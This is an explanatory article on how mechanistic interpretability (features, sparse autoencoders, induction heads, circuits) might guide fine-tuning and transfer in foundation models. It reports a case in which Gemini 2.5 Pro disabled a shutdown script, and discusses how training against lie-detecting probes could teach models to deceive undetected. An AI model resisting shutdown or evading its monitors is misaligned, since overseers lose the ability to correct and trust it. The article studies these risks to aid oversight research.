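# Using mechanistic interpretability to improve transfer in foundation models

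## Transfer, features and circuits: the background

A foundation model is a large neural network trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. The best-known kind are the language models behind chatbots, and there are others for images, speech and medical scans. Mechanistic interpretability studies which properties of an input such networks represent internally and how they compute an output from those representations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "mechanistic" for work on the mechanisms behind generalisation, which is a network's ability to handle a whole class of problems and not only the examples in its training data.

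This connects the field to an old practical problem. Developers design the training process, but they do not choose the mechanism it produces and seldom know which one they have. Some mechanisms keep working when the task or the data change, while others fail. A number of researchers now hope that examining a model's internals can help them train models with more robust mechanisms.

### Pretraining and post-training

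Pretraining is the first and longest phase of training. A language model receives text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. It is about 0.1 if that probability was 90% and about 2.3 if it was 10%. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's weights (also called parameters, of which large models have billions) slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over an enormous body of text.

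Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards. One common form is supervised fine-tuning. The developers supply pairs of a prompt x and a good answer y, and training minimises

L = −E[ log p(y | x) ],

where E stands for the average over the dataset. This is the pretraining loss again, counted only on the answers that the developers want. More loosely, fine-tuning is any further training of a pretrained model on a smaller and more specific dataset.

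Reinforcement learning does without ready-made answers. The model generates an answer y of its own, a reward function r(x, y) scores it, and training maximises the expected reward

J = E[ r(x, y) ].

The reward may come from a second network that imitates human preferences, or from a rule such as a check on the final number in a calculation. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives both objectives in this form. In practice, supervised fine-tuning trains a model towards particular wordings, while reinforcement learning favours any answer that scores well, however the model reached it.

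In-context learning does not change a model's weights. The user puts a few solved examples in the prompt, followed by a new question, and the model continues the pattern. Researchers can measure this ability by the model's score on the new question. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, prefer a broader measure. They subtract the loss at the 50th token of a text from the loss at the 500th, and average over many texts. The more negative the result, the more the model gains from the earlier text. This measure does not depend on the choice of task, but they acknowledge that it cannot isolate a particular skill.

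### Transfer

Transfer is the effect of training on one task or domain on performance in another. To measure it, researchers score a model on task B, train it on task A, and score it on B again:

transfer from A to B = score on B after training on A − score on B before.

If a model answers 60% of law questions correctly before training on mathematics problems and 63% after, the transfer is positive, at 3 points. If its score falls to 57%, the transfer is negative. The training data must exclude B (here, law), since otherwise the change measures ordinary learning. Pretraining has no useful "before" score, so the natural comparison is with a model that learned B from scratch.

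Zhang and colleagues used the usual set-up. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on LIMO, a set of 817 mathematics problems with worked solutions, and compared the scores before and after on the separate domains of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with subjects from law to physics. Reporting the domains separately is sensible because a gain of 4 points in one subject and a loss of 4 in another would average to zero, which would look like no transfer. Zhang and colleagues note that improvement on a target task often lowers performance in other domains, and they cite work in which better reasoning went together with lower robustness.

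Sometimes the task stays the same and only the data change. Test data that differ systematically from the training data are called out-of-distribution. A model can do very well on new examples from the same source as its training data and still do badly on out-of-distribution data. One frequent reason is that it relies on a spurious cue, a property that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognised fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them, a cue that works only in pictures of that kind.

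### Features as directions

Nearly all the research on language models' internals concerns the transformer, the architecture that most of them share. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several attention heads, which move information between positions: a head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position it can draw on, and copies most from the positions whose keys match the query best. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to what is already there. In the simplified notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, which leaves out a rescaling step, layer n computes

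hₙ = hₙ₋₁ + aₙ + mₙ,

where aₙ is the output of the attention heads and mₙ that of the MLP. The running sum h is the residual stream. Because it is a sum, researchers can take it apart again and ask what a single component contributed.

The values that a network computes for a given input are its activations, and each neuron, or unit of the network, produces one of these values. Interpreting activations one neuron at a time works poorly, because many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. The standard explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has dimensions. This is possible because a space of a few thousand dimensions has room for only a few thousand directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles, and a network can use these to represent properties. Each neuron then helps represent many properties.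 Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, because neurons can come to respond to several concepts for other reasons.

A feature, accordingly, is a property of the input that a model represents internally, usually as a direction in its activations. If φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the directions, the activations are approximately a weighted sum

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …,

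and αᵢ is the strength of feature i on the current input. The projection of h onto φᵢ gives an estimate of that strength. Barez and colleagues ask for two things before they call something a feature: its activation must predict the presence of the concept, and it must make a causal difference to behaviour that involves the concept. They also report counterexamples to the idea that every feature is a single straight direction, some of which need several dimensions or a curved surface. The straight direction is best taken as an approximation that often works. Nor does finding one direction for a concept show that the model has no others for the same concept.

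### Probes, ablation and steering

There are three standard ways to check whether a direction represents a given property, and each establishes something different.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from a model's activations. The researcher collects activations for inputs with known labels and fits a linear function from the activations to the labels. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that any later layer uses it. A powerful enough probe may even compute the property itself rather than read it from the activations. To guard against this, researchers can train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and count only the accuracy above that baseline.

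Ablation removes a component or a direction to see what depends on it. To remove a direction w from the activations h, one subtracts the part of h that lies along w:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.

Removing the component of h = (3, 4) along w = (1, 0) leaves (0, 4). If performance on a task then drops, whatever was removed is causally necessary for that performance. Unchanged performance is harder to interpret, since the network may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same answer in another way.

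Steering adds a direction instead:

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. In the example above, steering along (1, 0) with α = 2 turns (3, 4) into (5, 4). A popular recipe for v is the difference between the mean activations on two sets of inputs, such as requests that a model refuses and similar requests that it grants. Adding or removing that direction can strongly alter how often the model refuses, which is good evidence that the direction matters. It is weaker evidence about what the direction means. Barez and colleagues warn that one intervention may disturb several features at once, or produce the expected behaviour through a pathway that the model does not normally use.

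### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only the concepts a researcher chose to look for, so researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) when they don't have a list of concepts to look for. An SAE is a small network that represents a model's activations as a few active features out of many thousands. It is trained separately on a large collection of those activations, which leaves the model unchanged.

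The encoder turns an activation vector h into a longer vector z of feature strengths:

z = ReLU(W h + b).

Here W is a matrix and b a vector, both learned, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder rebuilds the original vector from those strengths:

ĥ = D z + c,

with c a constant offset. Each column of the matrix D is the direction of one feature, so the second equation is the weighted sum of directions from before, now with the directions learned from data. Training minimises

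loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

averaged over the activations. The term ‖h − ĥ‖² is the reconstruction loss and penalises the SAE for losing information. The term ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the feature strengths and penalises it for using many features at once. The number λ sets the balance between them.

According to Barez and colleagues, the vector z is commonly 4 to 8 times as long as h in a model's middle layers, so a model with 4,000 numbers in its residual stream would get an SAE with 16,000 to 32,000 features. Training penalises the sum of the strengths as a stand-in for the number of active features, because that number does not change when the strengths change slightly and so provides no useful gradient. An SAE could lower this penalty by making every strength tiny and every column of D correspondingly long, so researchers usually fix the length of the columns at 1. Even then, the penalty pushes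 strengths below their proper values. The top-k variant, which Zhang and colleagues describe, avoids this problem because it needs no penalty term. It keeps the k largest entries of the encoder's output and sets the others to zero. Values of k between 32 and 150 are common.

The training objective rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction, which does not guarantee that people can understand the resulting features. To interpret a feature, researchers collect the inputs on which it is most active and look for what they have in common, or have a language model do so. A feature is interpretable if this yields a description that a person can understand and that predicts when the feature will be active on other inputs. Researchers can then steer along the feature or ablate it to test whether the concept affects the model's behaviour as the description suggests. A feature that is not interpretable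 may still strongly affect the model's behaviour, since networks can represent things for which people have no word.

An SAE also lets researchers compare a model's features before and after training. In one such comparison, Zhang and colleagues found that just 100 features accounted for a quarter of the total change.

### Circuits and the induction head

Models use circuits to compute with the features they represent. A circuit is a set of connected model components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The components may be attention heads, MLPs or individual features, and the connections are the paths by which one affects another. Searching for the components or parameters that cause a behaviour is called localisation. Researchers ask whether a circuit is causally necessary and whether it is sufficient, meaning that the behaviour survives when they overwrite everything outside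 the circuit with activations from a different input. Few circuits pass every test, and Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of a behaviour's variance.

The best-studied example is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. In the sequence A B … A, where A and B are any two tokens, it predicts B. For instance, A and B might be the first name and surname of a character in a story. The computation needs two heads in different layers.

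1. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information from each token to the position after it. The residual stream at B now holds the fact that the token here is B and the fact that the token before it was A.
2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query at the second A, which amounts to a search for positions that come directly after an A. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) places the link between the two heads in the key: the copied information enters the key at B, and so the key matches the query.
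3. The induction head attends to B and copies it, which raises the probability of B as the next token.

To find such heads in large models, Olsson and colleagues test them on a random sequence of tokens that appears twice. During the second appearance, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current one the first time (prefix matching) and raise that token's probability (copying). Because the tokens are random, knowledge of common phrases can't help.

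This circuit is attractive for transfer because it implements a rule rather than a table of memorised word pairs, and the rule applies whatever A and B are. It can therefore work on text quite unlike the training data, as long as the early part of the text is a fair guide to the later part.

The evidence that the circuit matters is good for small models and more circumstantial for large ones. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training and ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. Induction heads appeared in a short window early in training, just as in-context learning improved sharply. In small models, ablating these heads greatly reduced in-context learning. The researchers also altered the architecture so that information about the previous token was available within a single layer. With this change, one-layer models acquired the in-context learning they otherwise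 mostly lack, and deeper models acquired it earlier. This is stronger evidence than the shared timing, because changing the mechanism changed whether and when the ability appeared. For large models the evidence is mainly correlational, and the researchers call the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning there a hypothesis.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained models on synthetic data and found that a model has several induction heads whose effects add up. Removing one head can therefore leave much of the ability they support in place and, as Barez and colleagues point out, a sudden jump in performance may be the sum of many gradual changes.

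### A worked example: the hospital marker

An invented classifier with only two features shows why any of this might matter to somebody who trains models. It examines medical scans for a disease that always shows as a lesion. Some of the scans also carry a marker that a particular hospital prints on its images. Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the classifier computes

score = 0.8 × hospital marker + 0.2 × lesion,

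and reports the disease if the score is above 0.5. Call this the marker model. Swapping the two weights gives the lesion model. There are four possible kinds of scan:

| Marker | Lesion | Truth | Marker model | Lesion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ill | 1.0, ill | 1.0, ill |
| 0 | 0 | healthy | 0.0, healthy | 0.0, healthy |
| 1 | 0 | healthy | 0.8, ill (wrong) | 0.2, healthy |
| 0 | 1 | ill | 0.2, healthy (wrong) | 0.8, ill |

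Suppose every scan in the training data has either both the marker and the lesion or neither, perhaps because the hospital with the marker is the one that takes the serious cases. Only the top two rows of the table occur, and both models are 100% accurate. In a new set of hospitals, the marker and the lesion are independent and each is present in half of the scans, so all four rows are equally common. The marker model's accuracy falls to 50%, which is chance, while the lesion model's accuracy stays at 100%.

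The two models have the same training accuracy, and they match on any other measure that depends only on their outputs on the training data, because their scores are equal whenever the marker and lesion agree. More scans from the same source would not distinguish them either.

The two models differ internally in how much weight they give the lesion. A probe for the lesion would not reveal this, because both models represent the lesion and the probe would succeed perfectly on both. Ablation does reveal it. If we set the marker feature to 0 and rerun the training scans, half of which show a lesion, the marker model's score never rises above 0.2, so it classifies every patient as healthy and its accuracy drops to 50%. The lesion model still scores 0.8 on every ill patient, and its accuracy stays at 100%. This experiment doesn't require scans that show only the marker or only the lesion, which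 the training data lack.

The example overstates the usefulness of interpretability in two ways. First, real networks have many features, none of them labelled, so researchers must find the relevant directions with tools that can mislead them. Second, a developer who already suspected the marker could paint it out of the images and see whether the predictions change, without access to the network's internals. Interpretability is most useful when nobody has thought of the cue or when it is hard to edit out of the input.

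After diagnosing a problem, developers still have to fix it. Raising the threshold to 0.9 lifts the marker model to 75% in the new hospitals, but no threshold gets it to 100%, because a healthy patient with the marker always scores higher than an ill one without it. The weights have to change, and in a real model that means changing the training. Sharkey and colleagues list better training among the goals of mechanistic interpretability, but they observed in early 2025 that developers still generally trained and debugged their systems by methods that do not rely on understanding the internals. Barez and colleagues outline a procedure in which developers would monitor a mechanism during training, adjust the data or the architecture when it went outside a preset range, and check the result. They know of studies that demonstrate single steps, but of no published system that runs the whole procedure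 at scale. The question is whether a developer who knows that a model relies on the hospital marker can train a better one than a developer who knows only its scores.

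## Four views on whether understanding a model should guide its training

A developer who discovers that a classifier relies on the hospital marker has four options. She can intervene in training so that the classifier learns to use the lesion. She can use the discovery to choose better scans and then train as usual. She can ignore the internals and collect scans from many more hospitals. Or she can use the ablation test only to check the finished classifier. Researchers defend each option as a general policy for foundation models, and some defend more than one.

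### Steering training from inside

Goodfire, a start-up that researches interpretability and sells the resulting tools, makes the most developed case for intervening in training. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, calls the programme "intentional design" and sets it out in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026). The company has a commercial stake in the idea. It had just raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026), a podcast interview with McGrath and Goodfire's technology chief, Dan Balsam.

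McGrath objects to the way developers correct mistakes, which he calls guess-and-check. They train a model, evaluate it, change the data or settings in a way they hope will help, and train it again. The evaluations come after the developers have paid for the training, and they catch only the faults somebody thought to test for. In control theory terms, training today is mostly open-loop, like a heater that runs for an hour whatever the temperature. McGrath wants training to be closed-loop, with interpretability providing feedback as a thermometer does in a thermostat.

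In *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, gives the example of a ChatGPT update, released by OpenAI in April 2025, that flattered users to an extreme degree. OpenAI's expert testers had noticed before the release that something felt "off". Ho argues that good debugging tools might have let them trace this vague impression to a specific change in the model.

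Part of the trouble is that post-training compresses many wishes into one number. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, explain why this hides what the data teach. Developers usually maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

E[ r(x, y) ] − β D(π‖π₀).

Here π₀ is the starting model and π the trained one, D measures how far their output probabilities differ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution has a known form:

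π\*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ).

Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward. If the reward is a sum of contributions from separate concepts, this factor is a product of one factor for each concept. Suppose β is 1 and two answers start out equally likely, but one gets 0.4 more reward for accuracy and 0.3 more for flattering the user. Training then makes it about twice as likely as the other, with accuracy contributing a factor of roughly 1.5 and flattery a factor of 1.35. A developer who sees only the total difference of 0.7 cannot tell whether it came from accuracy or flattery. If the developer could subtract the reward for flattery, only the factor of 1.5 for accuracy would remain. The decomposition assumes that the rewarded behaviours are statistically independent, which is doubtful for pairs like flattery and politeness.

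McGrath wants developers to choose what each datapoint teaches. In his example, a model trained on many texts that solve sums in the voice of a pirate gets better at mathematics but also starts to talk like a pirate. Under intentional design, interpretability tools would split each weight update into labelled parts, and a language model with a written set of principles would decide which parts to keep. A user's complaint about the pirate talk could then change the weights directly. McGrath argues that an expert's comment in plain language contains far more information than a score, and that ordinary training discards most of it. He concedes that there are other ways to address the pirate talk, such as generating the same solutions in normal English, but says his method needs no additional data and works on each example during training.

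McGrath reports that the obvious way to do this, deleting the pirate part of every update, fails. Backpropagation works out how each weight should change to lower the loss, so as long as pirate talk lowers the loss, training will find other weights that produce it. Goodfire's principle is therefore to remove the incentive to learn the unwanted behaviour rather than fight backpropagation. For instance, developers can add a prompt during training that asks for pirate talk. The prompt already accounts for the style, so training pushes the model less to adopt it in general, and the developers leave the prompt out at test time.

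A well-known objection to any such programme comes from the computer scientist Rich Sutton, whose essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that general methods that use more computation end up beating methods with human knowledge built in. McGrath accepts the lesson but denies that it counts against him. He proposes using more computation in backpropagation itself, in the form of a language model's judgement, rather than writing networks by hand or hard-wiring human rules. He expects this to produce a larger benefit per unit of computation. This is a fair answer to the objection, but whether the extra computation would help more there than in a longer training run is an empirical question, and his essay does not compare the two using the same amount of computation.

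McGrath says current techniques can shape only fairly simple behaviours. The tools mostly find straight directions, although many representations are curved, and the meaning of a feature may drift during training. He expects the early benefits in post-training, because by then the model has formed most of its representations. According to The Cognitive Revolution's summary of the interview, he and Balsam agree that the techniques are immature and probably should not be used to train frontier models yet.

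The programme also needs models to be understandable. Ho is optimistic because researchers can inspect every weight and repeat any experiment, which biologists cannot do with a living cell. In October 2026 his colleague Nick Cammarata went further, arguing that poor tools had made individual neurons look more confusing than they are. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), he found one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that making sense of some of what a neuron does cannot guarantee a complete picture. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), called the work an important update but not a sign that researchers will soon solve interpretability. Nanda's point is serious for intentional design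 because unwanted learning could move into parts nobody has labelled.

Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes its product, Silico, a platform with an agent that plans and runs experiments on a customer's model, diagnostics for problems such as undertraining, and tools for changing the model's behaviour. Customers have to request early access. Goodfire promises that they can make a model generalise further from the same or less data, which is the claim closest to transfer, but it gives no measurement of this, though it does give figures for other results. Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* credits interpretability-guided training with cutting one language model's hallucinations by 58%, although McGrath said in the interview that much of the improvement came from prompting the model to check itself while answering.

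A newer part of Silico is used before training starts. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) describes passing a dataset through a model to see which concepts training would strengthen or weaken. The customer can then change the training process, or change only the data and train as usual.

### Using internals to choose the data

Changing only the data is the more cautious option. Nobody has written a manifesto for it, but it is implicit in methods that examine a model's internals to choose its training data or settings and leave the training algorithm unchanged. The people who develop these methods don't necessarily object to intentional design, and at Goodfire the two groups overlap.

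Harmless-looking data can give a model unintended biases. Because checking for these after fine-tuning is resource-intensive, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to predict them beforehand from the model's average activations on the candidate data. Zhang and colleagues likewise hope to use their SAE comparisons to forecast transfer from features. Other work starts from a known fault and looks for its source. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traces a model's new compliance with certain harmful requests to particular datapoints, which the researchers remove before retraining. The model belongs to the OLMo series from the research institute Ai2, which makes its training pipeline public. Ai2 argues that developers who adapt a model need to know which training choices changed its behaviour, and that an open pipeline lets them find out by experiment.

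There are good reasons to change only the training data. A forecast takes much less compute than a training run and can reveal behaviour that no one would have written a test for. In the preference dataset behind the OLMo models, Goodfire found a cluster of fan fiction about characters who pass wind in a pond and kill the fish. The preferred answer wrote the scene and the rejected one declined. Developers can read such examples and decide whether they want them, which is much harder with a proposed change to a billion weights.

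Choosing data also avoids the need to modify existing training software, which already does ordinary training. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Neel Nanda predicts that frontier laboratories would find it very painful to build the use of model internals into their highly optimised training systems. One reader disagreed, estimating that the work would take a few days.

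But data selection can only work with the examples available. In the hospital example, every training scan has either both the marker and the lesion or neither, so if the developer removes the scans with the marker, she removes every ill patient. If she knows about the marker, she can look for new scans with only one of the two, but if she can't get them, she has to change the training itself. Filtering is also crude, because dropping the pirate texts means dropping the mathematics in them. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its answers during training, so, as McGrath points out, developers can't simply read the data in advance.

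This view overlaps with intentional design. Bhalla and colleagues treat data filtering, special prompts, steering during training and corrections to the reward as four ways to stop training from reinforcing an unwanted concept. On their account, the choice between them is largely practical. For example, filtering works better for a concept that appears in a few identifiable examples than for one that runs through the whole dataset.

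### Trying simple methods first

Sutton's lesson can also support training a model without using its internals as a guide. If a developer trains on scans from hundreds of hospitals with different markers and patients, no single marker predicts the disease, but the lesion still does. She does not need to know that the classifier ever used a marker. On this argument, broader data and more computation correct for spurious cues, and studying one model's features loses much of its value when the next model comes out.

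The argument is strongest where varied data are easy to get. Bhalla and colleagues doubt that it applies to post-training, where the main problems are the quality of the data and rewards that only approximate what developers want. They cite work in which scaling up made matters worse. This is plausible because a larger sample of the same human preferences will contain the same preference for flattery. McGrath adds that broad data are an expensive way to guard against problems that developers still have to guess at.

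Some interpretability researchers have also become more sceptical of elaborate tools. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), judging progress by how accurately and sparsely the SAEs reconstructed activations. The team later concluded that it had learned little from these measures about what SAEs were good for. When Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried SAEs on a practical task in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), simple linear probes did better, and the team cut back its SAE research.

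By the end of that year they had published a general lesson in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They argued that researchers should pick a concrete task on which success would show real progress, start with the simplest methods, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and turn to complicated methods only when those fail. The team calls this minimalism. They no longer believe that methods for examining a model's internals are inherently more rigorous.

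One of their cases gives a fair reason not to start with the most elaborate tool. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems, which looked like resistance to human control. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found confusion about which of two instructions took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model complied every time, so they did not need to examine its activations. Written reasoning will not reveal every fault, though, because a model may rely on a cue that does not appear there.

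The DeepMind team does not claim that developers can always ignore a model's internals. Two of the simple methods it recommends, probes and steering, depend on them, and it still values SAEs for discovering things that nobody thought to look for. It also supervised a project on changing what fine-tuning teaches, because developers cannot realistically remove some cues from the data, such as hints that would let a capable model tell it is in training. Method minimalism puts the burden of proof on complex methods, and the team says it would welcome one that demonstrably works. McGrath proposes much the same test, which is whether interpretability makes training produce the desired result. He and the DeepMind team differ mainly in how often they expect complex methods to outperform simple ones.

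### Keeping interpretability as an independent check

Even if interpretability tools outperformed other training methods, there would be a reason to keep them out of training. Machine-learning researchers keep a test set out of the training data because a good score on examples the model has already seen proves little. In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, discussed using interpretability as a similar test. Developers would train a model by other means and then look inside it for signs of deception or hidden goals. Mowshowitz popularised a stricter rule, under the name "the most forbidden technique", against ever training a model on the output of the tools used to understand it.

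The danger is easiest to see with an imperfect detector, such as a probe that catches 90% of a model's lies. Before anyone trains against the probe, the absence of an alarm is good evidence that the model is being honest. If training then penalises every alarm, the model can avoid the penalty by not lying or by lying only in ways the probe misses. The alarms stop in both cases, so developers can no longer use the probe to tell which has happened.

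Training on behaviour carries a similar risk, because a model can learn to look good. A reply to Nanda's essay explains why internals might still deserve special treatment. If developers train on behaviour, they can check the model's written reasoning, and if that becomes unreliable, they can check its activations. If they also train on the activations, they may have nothing left to check. The reply also predicts that laboratories will adopt any useful method unless somebody has already shown that it teaches models to hide things, and argues that they should demand evidence of safety first.

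McGrath calls this a real tension and suggests using some interpretability techniques for training and different ones for testing. Training needs tools that take little enough compute to run at every step, while a test before release can use slow, thorough ones. He admits this plan is limited because the most successful tools share an assumption about how models represent things, so a model that learned to escape one of them might escape others.

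Nanda replies differently, arguing that the test set may not be worth much yet, since he knows of no lie detector that he trusts. He also thinks the risk varies a lot with the method and the purpose. Using a model's internals to train it to write tidier code worries him less than using them to train it not to deceive. Training tends toward the easiest solution, so an intervention is more likely to last if the model has another good way to do the task. In the hospital example, the lesion predicts the disease as accurately as the marker does, so the classifier loses no accuracy when an intervention steers it off the marker. But where flattery earns reward, an intervention against it has to withstand constant pressure from training. Nanda does not know whether using internals to train frontier models would do more good than harm, and he wants researchers to find out.

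A strict ban is also harder to define than it looks. A developer who repeatedly audits a model and changes its training data until the audit comes out clean is selecting for models that pass the audit. This applies far less pressure than gradient descent would, but it still makes the audit a less independent test.

### The facts in dispute

This disagreement is partly about values, especially how much risk people will accept for a better model, but much of it is about facts. One question is whether fine-tuning reuses a model's existing mechanisms or builds new ones. If it reuses them, features that researchers label beforehand are a better guide to training. Another question is whether a model that transfers badly lacks the right features or has them but relies on others. More varied data could supply missing features, but a model that already has the right ones may need only a small adjustment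 to use them.

Using a model's internals to choose training data is justified only if its features can be used to predict transfer better than simpler methods, such as having a language model read the dataset. Intentional design also requires that developers can work out which parameters to train by finding the components behind a behaviour, and that they can prevent fine-tuning from teaching the model a feature that the data reward. Whether they can also direct pretraining towards a mechanism that does not exist yet is a separate question. All of these uses depend on whether interpretability tools describe models accurately. The case for keeping interpretability out of training depends on whether training against the tools makes them unreliable.

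## Whether fine-tuning reuses existing mechanisms or builds new ones

A developer who wants to use a model's internals to guide fine-tuning has to start by studying the pretrained model, because the fine-tuned one does not exist yet. Her findings stay useful only if fine-tuning reuses the mechanisms she identified. If fine-tuning builds a new mechanism instead, her findings describe a computation the model no longer performs, and they may lead her to target the wrong layer.

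Reuse can also be a problem, because a fine-tuned model that no longer shows a behaviour may still contain the mechanism for it, and later training on an unrelated task could bring the behaviour back.

### Which layers transfer between image networks

Researchers first studied this in image networks, one layer at a time. Networks trained on photographs tend to learn similar first layers whatever their task, and these layers detect blobs of colour and edges at particular angles. The last layer is specific to its task because it outputs that task's categories. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) measured how general each layer in between was by starting new networks with layers from trained ones. Transfer weakened as the two tasks grew less alike, though features from a distant task could still work better than random ones. *On the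 Transferability of Representations in Neural Networks Between Datasets and Tasks* (Fayek, Cavedon and Wu, 2018) summarises the result as early layers transferring better than late ones.

Yosinski's team was surprised to find that networks with copied features generalised better even after fine-tuning on the new dataset. One would expect this advantage to fade if fine-tuning simply overwrote the copied features, but its persistence does not prove that the network still uses them. *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2019) points out that pretrained weights also help by stabilising the size of the gradient, the signal used to update each weight during training. Smoother training and reusable features would both raise the final score, so we cannot separate their effects using the score alone.

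### Old capabilities under a thin wrapper

One way to find out what fine-tuning does to a skill is to build a model whose skills are known in advance. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built such models in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They made some by compiling a short program into a transformer's weights with a tool called Tracr. They trained others from scratch on strings of letters from an invented grammar, with a marker before each string that specified the task.

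The main task was counting. Pretraining taught the model to count the a's, b's or c's in a string, depending on the marker, and fine-tuning then trained it only to count b's. Into some of the fine-tuning data the researchers planted a spurious cue, by making sure that the string had exactly one more b than it had a's. A model that can already count a's can then get the right answer without counting b's at all:

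answer = g(f(x)), where f(x) = number of a's in x and g(n) = n + 1.

This correctly gives 5 for a string with four a's and five b's, but it also gives 5 for a string with four a's and two b's, which is wrong. The researchers call g a wrapper, a small change on top of an otherwise unchanged capability.

They varied the share of pretraining examples that involved counting b's, from one in a thousand to three in ten. When the share was very low, the fine-tuned model generally did well only on test strings that contained the cue. When it was higher, the model also did well on strings without the cue, even if most of the fine-tuning data contained it, though not if all of it did. This may be the paper's most useful result for transfer, because it means two developers could fine-tune on identical data and get different mechanisms if their pretrained models had different skills.

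Had the model with little practice lost the ability to count a's? Jain and colleagues checked in several ways.

- They searched for neurons whose removal would improve performance on the old task. After fine-tuning with a small learning rate (the setting for how far each training step moves the weights), removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the counting of a's and damaged the counting of b's.
- They trained linear probes on the intermediate layers, which could usually still recover the number of a's.
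- They fine-tuned the model again on the old task. It relearned to count a's perfectly in about 3,000 steps, while a comparison model pretrained to count b's needed 4,500 steps and a larger learning rate. Models that had practised counting b's in pretraining got the old skill back in 100 to 1,000 steps.
- They looked at the attention heads of the compiled models, which went on attending to the a's after most kinds of fine-tuning.

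Removing neurons provides the best of this evidence. Deleting a handful of neurons could hardly create the ability to count, so the model must already have had it. By contrast, a probe shows only that the information is present, and the difference between 3,000 and 4,500 steps is not large.

The researchers then tested small language models trained on simple children's stories. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing stories with a plot twist, then trained them to write twists again. One such model and a control model, which had never seen a twist in pretraining, both started with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned model wrote twists in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. After 300 steps, the rates were 69% and 44%, and by 3,000 steps the control had caught up. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each is based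 on very few stories, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single gap.

Old skills did not always survive intact. A larger learning rate sometimes made the count of a's harder to recover, and in the compiled models it could redirect attention to the b's if the data contained no cue. These are also tiny models with sharply defined skills, and Jain and colleagues do not expect every capability of a large model to fit their definition. Relearning speed is also a behavioural test, so a developer who only wants to know whether an unwanted skill has survived can retrain a copy of the model for a few steps and see how quickly the skill returns, without examining the model's internals.

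### One circuit in four language models

Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied a case of real transfer in a full-sized language model. Fine-tuning Llama-7B on arithmetic improves its entity tracking, which is keeping track of facts about the different things a text describes. Their test prompts put seven objects in seven boxes ("The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q…") and end with "Box F contains the", so the correct next word is "apple". Guessing randomly among the seven objects would give 14% accuracy. Llama-7B scored 66% before the arithmetic fine-tuning and 82% after it, although the arithmetic data contained no boxes.

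To find the circuit, the researchers ran the model on a prompt and on a scrambled version with random boxes and objects. They copied the activations along one path between two components from the scrambled run into the original run, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. Working backwards from the output, they kept the paths with the largest effect and pruned the result to 72 attention heads, which work in four groups.

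1. Structure readers collect information about the part of the text in which the box first appears.
2. Position detectors use this to work out where in the list the right object stands.
3. Position transmitters carry that position to the end of the prompt.
4. Value fetchers attend to that position and copy the object they find there.

Evidence that the model tracks positions comes from an experiment that copied the position heads' activations from a prompt whose answer was the third object into a different prompt whose answer was the first object. The model then tended to name the third object in the second prompt. If the heads had carried the object's name or the box's label, it would have named something else.

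The researchers next tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B. They replaced the output of each remaining head with its average and left the MLPs unchanged. One model, Goat-7B, learned arithmetic through LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices. FLoat-7B learned from the same data with all its weights trainable.

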